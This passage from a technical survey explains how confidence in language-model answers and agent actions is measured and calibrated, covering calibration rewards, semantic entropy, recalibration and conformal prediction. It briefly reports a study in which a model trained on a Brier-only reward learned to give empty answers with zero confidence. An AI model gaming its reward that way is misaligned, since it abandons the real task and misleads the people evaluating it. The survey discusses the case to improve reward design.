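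*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap by varying the temperature at which a model sampled its forecasts. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement among repeated answers fell from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Accuracy also stayed flat over that range, at about 37%, so the model was overconfident throughout, but its confidence did not need to fall as the temperature rose. The software applies temperature after the model has computed its token probabilities, so the model cannot directly detect the setting. The result is therefore weak evidence of poor self-assessment, but it shows that a model's answers can become more varied without its stated confidence falling.

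### Training with a calibration reward

A developer can make the stated number count by including it in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from that reward:

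R = y − (c − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, which here is the number the model states. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this 32 times for each question.
2. A program checks each answer against the known solution and computes R. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.
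3. The training algorithm compares the 32 responses, then makes those with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the model's expected reward for stating different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
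| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The true probability earns the most, and this holds for any question. If p is the chance that the answer is right, averaging over the two outcomes and simplifying gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c = p, so stating any other number lowers the reward. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 avoids the Brier penalty, but it earns 0, compared with 0.36 for the honest answer.

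If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer would earn −0.24 on average and the deliberately wrong one would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. A logarithmic penalty can cause the same collapse even when the reward includes correctness, because the penalty can outweigh the one point for a right answer. This happened in a toy task with very uncertain outcomes, but not when the researchers used the logarithmic penalty on ordinary questions.

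### Gains in and out of the training domain

The main experiment used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For training, Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face different degrees of uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

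| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone made the stated confidences useless for ranking, because nearly all of them were between 0.9 and 1. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also did slightly better than the classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to predict whether each answer was right.

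On the other sets, RLCR cut ECE by more than half relative to the correctness reward, but the remaining average error of 0.21 is still too large for a threshold like the airline's. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so their confidences added up to more than 1. Results also varied from set to set. On the common-sense questions, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained with the correctness reward looked well calibrated only because it was nearly certain of everything.

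The gain comes mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis. Rewarding abstention was less effective. A model that earned half a point for "I don't know" still had an ECE of 0.31 when the researchers later asked it for a number, because the reward had trained it only to judge whether its chance of success was above or below one half.

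Models trained on mathematics show the same pattern. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, also became better calibrated with little change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, Qwen3's AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, so its stated confidence became more realistic on average but was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

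### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Calibration training might teach a model to recognise its errors, or it might teach the model something easier that usually coincides with being right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tested this with ten small open models. Each model had to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model together with a linear probe that produced the prediction, and held out whole topics for the test.

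Accuracy here means the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, regardless of which option is most likely. It is the rescaled entropy from *Functional Entropy*, 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M answer options.

Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gave the 97% to the correct option instead, its accuracy would be 0.97 but its consistency would still be 0.88, so a score that tracks consistency would be the same in both cases.

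Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. Part of that gain may come from using a probe instead of a written number. The predictions tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical topics absent from its training, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The probe gave high predictions for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. No prediction fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

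On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, because their difficulty fell between levels the model had practised. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

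Yax and colleagues' explanation is that the concentration of a model's own probabilities is available for any question, so the model can learn to use it early in training and apply it everywhere. To learn where it is confidently wrong, the model needs examples of its own mistakes, which help only with similar questions. This may also be why RLCR was so much better calibrated on HotpotQA than on other sets, though nobody has tested this. RLCR models reason at length before they state a number, whereas the models in this experiment did not reason and were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

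Consistency is still a useful signal, because a capable model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer, but it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose the airline agent misreads the rule on basic economy tickets in the same way every time. Training on trivia or medicine would probably leave it confident in the forbidden change, whereas training on labelled rebookings could lower that confidence. Yax and colleagues conclude that consistent errors on unfamiliar requests may be impossible to detect from inside the model. The airline would then need an outside check, such as a program that looks up the fare class and blocks the change.

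## Agreement among repeated answers

An analyst can also measure a model's consistency by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The confidence score is high if the answers agree and low if they differ. This method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on closed models, but every score requires several answers.

### Majority share

The simplest score is the majority share, the proportion of samples that match the most common answer. If the airline agent has to state a passenger's fare class and answers "economy" in seven of ten samples and "basic economy" in the other three, the share is 0.7. The analyst sets the temperature above zero so that the samples can differ. Xia and colleagues also describe methods that reword the question or insert meaningless characters such as extra line breaks.

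Counting identical answers works for names, numbers and multiple-choice options, but not for sentences. Ten correct answers worded ten different ways would have a majority share of 0.1.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, found a way to compare longer texts. The model writes a main passage and then N more passages from the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model reads each extra passage and answers whether it supports a given sentence of the main one. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's inconsistency score:

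S(i) = (1/N) · Σₙ xᵢₙ

The reasoning is that a fact the model has learned should recur in most passages, while an invented detail should vary between them.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people with Wikipedia articles. Human annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences to be accurate. With 20 extra passages, a passage's average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. With four extra passages, the correlation was 0.76. Replacing the extra passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86, so agreement was a useful but weaker substitute for outside evidence.

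### The semantic entropy algorithm

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, the spread of answers over distinct meanings, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it into the following procedure:

1. Sample M answers to the question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. Sample one more at a temperature of 0.1. This last answer is the one whose correctness the score should predict.
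2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
3. Find the probability of each group. If token probabilities are available, add up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Otherwise, use the group's share of the M answers.
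4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(group) · ln p(group)

Farquhar and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy, the version that only counts answers, performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

The entailment check in step 2 takes the question into account, so "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". Either a small classifier or a general language model can run the check. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their classifier was right about 93% of the time on one question set and 96% on another.

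Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer usually entails a vague one. "It leaves on Tuesday at three" entails "It leaves on Tuesday", but the vaguer answer is also compatible with a six o'clock departure. This requirement can cause false alarms. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave only the year a television service was launched and others gave the full date, so the algorithm put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

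### A worked example

Suppose the airline agent has to tell a passenger when the new flight leaves, and ten samples produce ten different wordings.

| Meaning | Example wording | Answers | p | −p · ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three o'clock | "Departure is at 15:00" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Six o'clock | "Your flight leaves at 6 pm" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Nine o'clock | "It takes off at nine" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

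The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If every wording counted as a separate answer, each would have a probability of 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is the maximum for ten answers, and it would be the same even if all ten wordings gave the same departure time.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores from different sample sizes are comparable. Here the result is 0.90/2.30 = 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1.

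The majority share in this example is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the other four answers all gave the same time as each other, or if they gave four different times. But semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 nats in the second.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of either score. If each sample has a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual answer, all ten will agree about 60% of the time, and in those cases the entropy will be zero.

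### Results in 2024 and since

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions drawn from trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the expected one. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both entropy over wordings and a probe on the model's activations.

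Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) retested the smaller Falcon model on the same five sources of questions. Semantic entropy beat entropy over wordings by 0.18 on life sciences and by 0.04 to 0.05 on trivia and Google searches. The two tied on general knowledge, and semantic entropy scored 0.03 lower on arithmetic. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04, so only the life-science difference is clear.

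*Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 methods on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. It used a score that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the wrong ones first. On factual questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.59 and the sequence probability of one answer scored 0.58. Sampling and grouping therefore added almost nothing on average, possibly because short factual answers leave little room for the paraphrases that grouping is meant to handle.

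Post-training may also have reduced the variety in answers that this method depends on. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Agreement scores are identical across these questions, so their AUROC there was exactly 0.5, while average token entropy reached 0.60. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the share of such questions only to 38%.

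The size of the effect depends on the model and on how the analyst groups the answers. In a direct comparison, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. The proportion was only 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model and 1% for a Mistral model. The 40% figure comes from grouping answers by shared word pairs. It rose to 79% when Liu grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

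### Consistent errors

Agreement is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that it does not cover errors a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training data. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

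Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this affects the scores in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for distinguishing inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a consistent error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and therefore look less certain.

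Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Agreement cannot detect consistent errors, so as a model improves, it misses a growing share of the errors that remain.

A second model can help, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised AUROC on consistent errors from 0.83 to as much as 0.88 for Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes a version that needs only the models' text. It pools answers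 from several models, then takes a vote or computes semantic entropy. Neither approach helps when all the models have learned the same misconception.

### Questions with several right answers

Answers can also differ when all of them are correct. *Why Don't You Know?* includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both and gives each half the time has a semantic entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With N equally likely correct answers, the entropy is ln N, so it grows with the number of correct answers even if the model knows them all.

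Ambiguous questions often cause the opposite error. The study removed essential context from 539 questions so that the only correct response was to ask for clarification, but the models almost never did. They tended to repeat one interpretation, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. On the study's scale, semantic entropy fell from 0.59 on questions with one right answer to 0.43 on questions with several, and to 0.44 when ambiguous questions were mixed in.

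For the passenger who wants "the later flight", the score helps only if the samples split between the two possible flights. If all ten are for the three o'clock flight, the score does not indicate that the agent should have asked which one the passenger meant.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Two paragraphs rarely entail each other, because each usually contains some detail that the other lacks, so grouping whole paragraphs by entailment would put nearly every sample in its own group. SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences instead, but Manakul and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain both true and false information. The alternative is to score individual claims.

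Farquhar and colleagues tried this on biographies of 21 little-known people that GPT-4 had written. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, without seeing the claim.
4. An entailment model groups these answers together with the original claim, and the analyst computes the semantic entropy.
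5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

The questions are needed because a model that rewrites a sentence may write about something else. If one version covers a person's family and the next covers their job, the difference doesn't indicate whether either is true.

Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest. The main source of error was that the questions sometimes missed the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, 150 claims require 2,700 new answers, or about 129 per biography.

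Claim scores show a reader which parts of a text to check, but not what the text leaves out. An agent's report to a passenger could contain only well-supported claims and still omit a change fee.

### When two actions are the same

Entailment is a relation between statements. A tool call is a request, so it is neither true nor false and cannot entail anything. What matters is its effect, which depends on the state of the environment:

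T(s, a) = (s′, o)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state afterwards, and o is the result the tool returns. Two actions a and b are equivalent in state s if T(s, a) = T(s, b).

Suppose one run of the airline agent looks up a booking by its reservation number and another searches by the passenger's name and travel date. The calls share almost no text, but they are equivalent because both return the same record and change nothing. If the passenger then books a second trip for the same day, the search by name returns two records and the calls are no longer equivalent.

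Identical calls can also have different effects. Two runs may make the same call to move a passenger to the three o'clock flight, but the call succeeds only if a seat is still free. A call that issues a $50 voucher issues a second one if the agent repeats it. Comparing only the text would count the calls in each example as perfect agreement.

Strict equivalence can also require too much or too little. If two runs assign different seats, they leave different databases, even though the passenger may have no preference. Runs that end with the same database can still differ in an important way if only one of them asked for confirmation before changing the booking. The analyst has to decide which differences matter for the task.

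Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested several practical definitions of agreement between agent runs. The table shows four of them.

| What the score compares | How it measures agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closing messages | Probability that they do not contradict each other | A false report of success agrees with a true one |
| Sets of actions | Share of tool names that both runs used | Ignores arguments, order and repetition |
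| Sequences of actions | Number of edits that turn one list of tool names into the other | Ignores arguments and penalises harmless reordering |
| Outcomes | A language model reads both transcripts and decides whether they reached the same result | Depends on the judgement of that model |

For example, two runs that each find the reservation, search for flights and change the booking have the same set and sequence of actions, even if one books the wrong day. Judging outcomes avoids this weakness if the model detects the wrong date. In their tests, judging outcomes and comparing sets of actions usually ranked among the best of these measures.

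### The cost of repeating whole runs

For a single question, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Xia and colleagues note that comparing the answers adds little, because entailment classifiers are much smaller than the models that write the answers. An agent has to repeat the whole run. If a rebooking takes 30 model calls, ten extra runs add 300 calls, plus the database queries and customer messages in each run. *LProp* (2026) used ten sampled runs for each of the sampling methods it tested on agents. Bouchard and Chauhan used only three extra runs per task, so an agreement score based on yes-or-no comparisons can take only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

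Besides the expense, ten real rebookings could charge the passenger ten times, send ten emails and take seats from other customers. An airline can avoid this by running the agent on a copy of its database and restoring the copy before each run. It would also need a simulated passenger, since a real one will not have the same conversation ten times. The simulated passenger may cause some of the disagreement, so Bouchard and Chauhan set theirs to temperature zero to limit this.

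A simulator also leaves out some important uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that unreliable tools and changing environments create uncertainty that can't be measured by examining the model. If the copied database never changes during a run, the agent may choose the same flight in all ten runs, even though that flight would have sold out in reality.

Resampling only the next action, without carrying it out, takes less compute. Just before the agent changes the booking, the software could sample ten drafts of that call and proceed only if they agree. This is safe and requires only ten short replies. But every draft follows the same transcript, so the drafts will almost certainly agree on any flight the agent has already chosen in its reasoning. To test that choice, the software has to resample from a point before the agent made it and rerun any tool calls after that point.

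## Why testing a confidence score needs correctness labels that are hard to get

Two methods can improve a confidence score, whether it comes from token probabilities, a stated number or agreement among samples. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy, and conformal prediction uses them to build a rule with a chosen error rate. Both need past answers or runs labelled as right or wrong.

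### Recalibration

Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to success rates on one set of labelled cases, then applies it to new ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a map with a single adjustable number often worked best. Their method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. For a single confidence score c, this amounts to

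c′ = σ(z/T), where z = log(c/(1 − c))

Here z is the score expressed as log odds, and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the T that gives the labelled outcomes the highest probability. If T is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. Sampling temperature involves the same division, but rescaling the confidence score doesn't change the model's answers.

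A single number can't correct every error. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so if runs scored 0.6 succeed only 40% of the time, no value of T will fix them. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the step function f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)²

subject to one condition, that f never decreases as c rises. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as binning in which the data determine where each bin begins and ends.

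Suppose the airline has labelled 100 runs of its agent:

| Raw score | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 0.85 |

Runs scored 0.8 succeeded less often than runs scored 0.7, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both their combined success rate, 22/40. The airline lets its agent rebook on its own only when the score is above 0.9. The top group's raw scores were above that threshold, but only 17 of its 20 runs succeeded, so recalibration lowers its score to 0.85 and no run qualifies. This conclusion is uncertain because, with so few runs, the group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

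Guo and colleagues tested these methods mainly on image classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. A map with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the labelled set and raised ECE to 0.255. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents temperature scaling and isotonic regression as standard tools, and researchers have also tried recalibration on agent runs.

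Temperature scaling and isotonic regression only remap scores, so neither can create discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling keeps individual scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring groups of scores but never reverses their order.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

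1. Choose an error rate α and collect n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, compute a score s that is high when the model is badly wrong. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute s for every candidate answer as if it were correct, and keep those with s ≤ q.

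Suppose the airline agent must work out which flight a passenger means, and the airline wants the right flight in the set 80% of the time. In nine labelled requests, the model's probabilities for the correct flight were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Since k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the rule keeps every flight with a probability of at least 0.30.

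A new passenger asks for "the later flight", and the model gives 0.55 to three o'clock, 0.35 to six o'clock and 0.10 to nine o'clock. The set contains the first two, so the agent should ask which one the passenger wants. If the model had given 0.92 to three o'clock, the set would contain only that flight and the agent could go ahead.

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ Pr(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

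where the upper limit also assumes that no two scores are equal. The reason is simple. If the new request comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has one of the eight lowest ranks with a probability of 8/10, and in those cases the rule keeps the correct flight.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores satisfy the guarantee, but the sets then have to be so large that they are useless. Like recalibration, conformal prediction is only useful if the score already separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. It also needs enough labels for the chosen error rate. With nine cases and a 5% error rate, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. The airline would need at least 19 cases for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

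The guarantee also holds only on average over all requests. If three quarters of the requests are easy, and the set contains the right flight for 95% of the easy requests but only 35% of the hard ones, the overall rate is still 80%.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

Nobody can list every paragraph a model might write the way an agent can list three flights, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide which claims to delete from a long answer. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a confidence method scores each one. For each labelled answer, the analyst finds the highest score given to a false claim. These scores replace s in the algorithm, and the rule deletes every claim in a new answer that scores q or lower.

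Suppose the highest-scoring false claim in each of four labelled replies to passengers scored 0.2, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.6. For an error rate of 20%, k is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest of these scores, 0.6. A new reply claims that the flight leaves at three (0.9), that the seat is by the window (0.7) and that the change is free (0.5). The rule deletes the last claim, which scored below 0.6. On average, at least 80% of replies filtered this way will contain no false claim, but some will have lost a true claim that the passenger needed.

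Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4. Their best method for scoring claims sampled five more answers and counted how many contained each claim. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, with roughly half of the claims removed. On questions from Google searches, it rose by about 15 percentage points, with a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose by about as much, with only a tenth of the steps removed.

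The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his newspaper career and his teaching but lost his date of birth and three supposed award nominations. Deleting steps from an argument can also undermine later steps that depend on them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

Labeling the answers took the most work. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, so they used Google to check GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each source themselves. They then split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, fitted the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The average result was very close to the target, but the results of single splits had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers,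 but an airline that calibrates once on so few replies could still easily end up several percentage points below its target.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. Requests drawn at random from the same month of customer traffic satisfy this, but labelled requests from March and a new one from the Christmas rush may not.

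*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested whether the guarantee held when the labelled answers came from a different source than the new ones. With Llama 3.2 3B scoring the claims, it frequently failed on all three question sets (biographies, mathematics and search questions). Entailment-based scoring methods had seemed robust with Qwen3 4B but got worse with Llama.

The steps of an agent's run violate the assumption even if the customers stay the same. Lin and colleagues explain that each step depends on the agent's earlier outputs, so errors at different steps are correlated. If the airline agent misreads the fare class at the second step, several later tool calls may be wrong for the same reason. An analyst who treats ten calls from that run as ten independent cases will think they have much more evidence than they do.

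Using the rule also changes the cases the agent encounters. If the agent stops to ask a question whenever its set contains two flights, its later steps start from conversations that are missing from the labelled data, because the agent never asked in the labelled runs.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier replies, tools create feedback loops and developers update their models. It recommends conformal methods designed for changing data. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold need a new label after each case to show whether the prediction set contained the right answer.

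Another option is to treat each whole run as one case, since runs for different customers can be exchangeable even if the steps within them are not. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does this to locate the decisive error in a run. It returns an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the error with a chosen probability, so that software can roll the agent back to an earlier state. The labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to find the decisive error in every calibration run.

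### Who decides that an answer is correct

An analyst needs correctness labels to recalibrate a score, set a conformal threshold or even calculate ECE and AUROC. On *τ-bench*, a program supplies the labels by comparing databases. A free-text answer has no database to compare, so researchers usually compare the answer with a reference, a correct answer written in advance. Software can measure how many words the two share or how similar their embeddings are. A person or an LLM judge can instead decide whether they mean the same thing.

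The most common measure of word overlap is ROUGE-L, which its inventor designed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines two ratios:

precision = words in the sequence / words in the answer

recall = words in the sequence / words in the reference

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as correct if F1 reaches a threshold, such as 0.3.

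| Reference | Answer | Actually correct? | F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | 1.00 | correct |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | yes | 0.29 | wrong |
| The morning flight to Boston | The evening flight to Boston | no | 0.80 | correct |

When the reference is one word, a correct answer of L words has an F1 of 2/(L + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, any answer longer than five words counts as wrong. At 0.5, another common choice, the limit is three words.

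*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, with human labels. Three people checked 200 answers that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave to search questions. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller on a random sample.

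Human labels can also be wrong. The three annotators' agreement was 0.80 on the same kind of scale. Annotators often check only whether an answer matches the reference, so their labels repeat any error in it.

### A length bias shared by score and label

Labelling errors are especially harmful when they are correlated with the confidence score being tested. If the score is the probability of the whole reply, it falls with every added word. The F1 of a correct answer also falls as the answer grows longer than the reference. A long correct answer can therefore get a low confidence score and be wrongly labelled incorrect, which counts in the score's favour in the test.

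Suppose a score depends on nothing but length:

| Answer | Score | True label | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.8 | correct | correct |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | correct | wrong |
| Short, wrong | 0.8 | wrong | wrong |
| Long, wrong | 0.3 | wrong | wrong |

With the true labels, the AUROC is 0.5. With the ROUGE labels, the one answer that still counts as correct ranks above two of the others and ties with the third, so the AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83, even though the score contains no information about correctness.

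*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that any bias shared by the score and the label distorts AUROC. If labelling errors are unrelated to the score, AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the methods keep the same ranking, given enough data and labels that are better than chance. If answers with higher confidence are more likely to be wrongly marked correct, AUROC comes out too high. If answers with lower confidence are more likely to be wrongly marked correct, it comes out too low. The size of this error differs between methods, so their ranking can change.

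The researchers then looked for this effect in practice. They had four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answer questions from four datasets, using one brief but complete sentence per answer. They calculated eight kinds of confidence score and labelled the answers in seven ways, including word overlap, embedding similarity and a judge based on Qwen2.5 72B. They also collected four human labels for each of 450 answers.

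The ranking of the confidence scores changed with the labelling method, most of all for sequence probability, its length-normalised version and probes on activations. Two baselines that used only the length of the answer gave the clearest sign of bias. They were competitive with real confidence scores under word overlap and embedding similarity, but came last when LLM judges supplied the labels. The judges also agreed best with the human annotators. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges, provided researchers check them against human labels on each new task.

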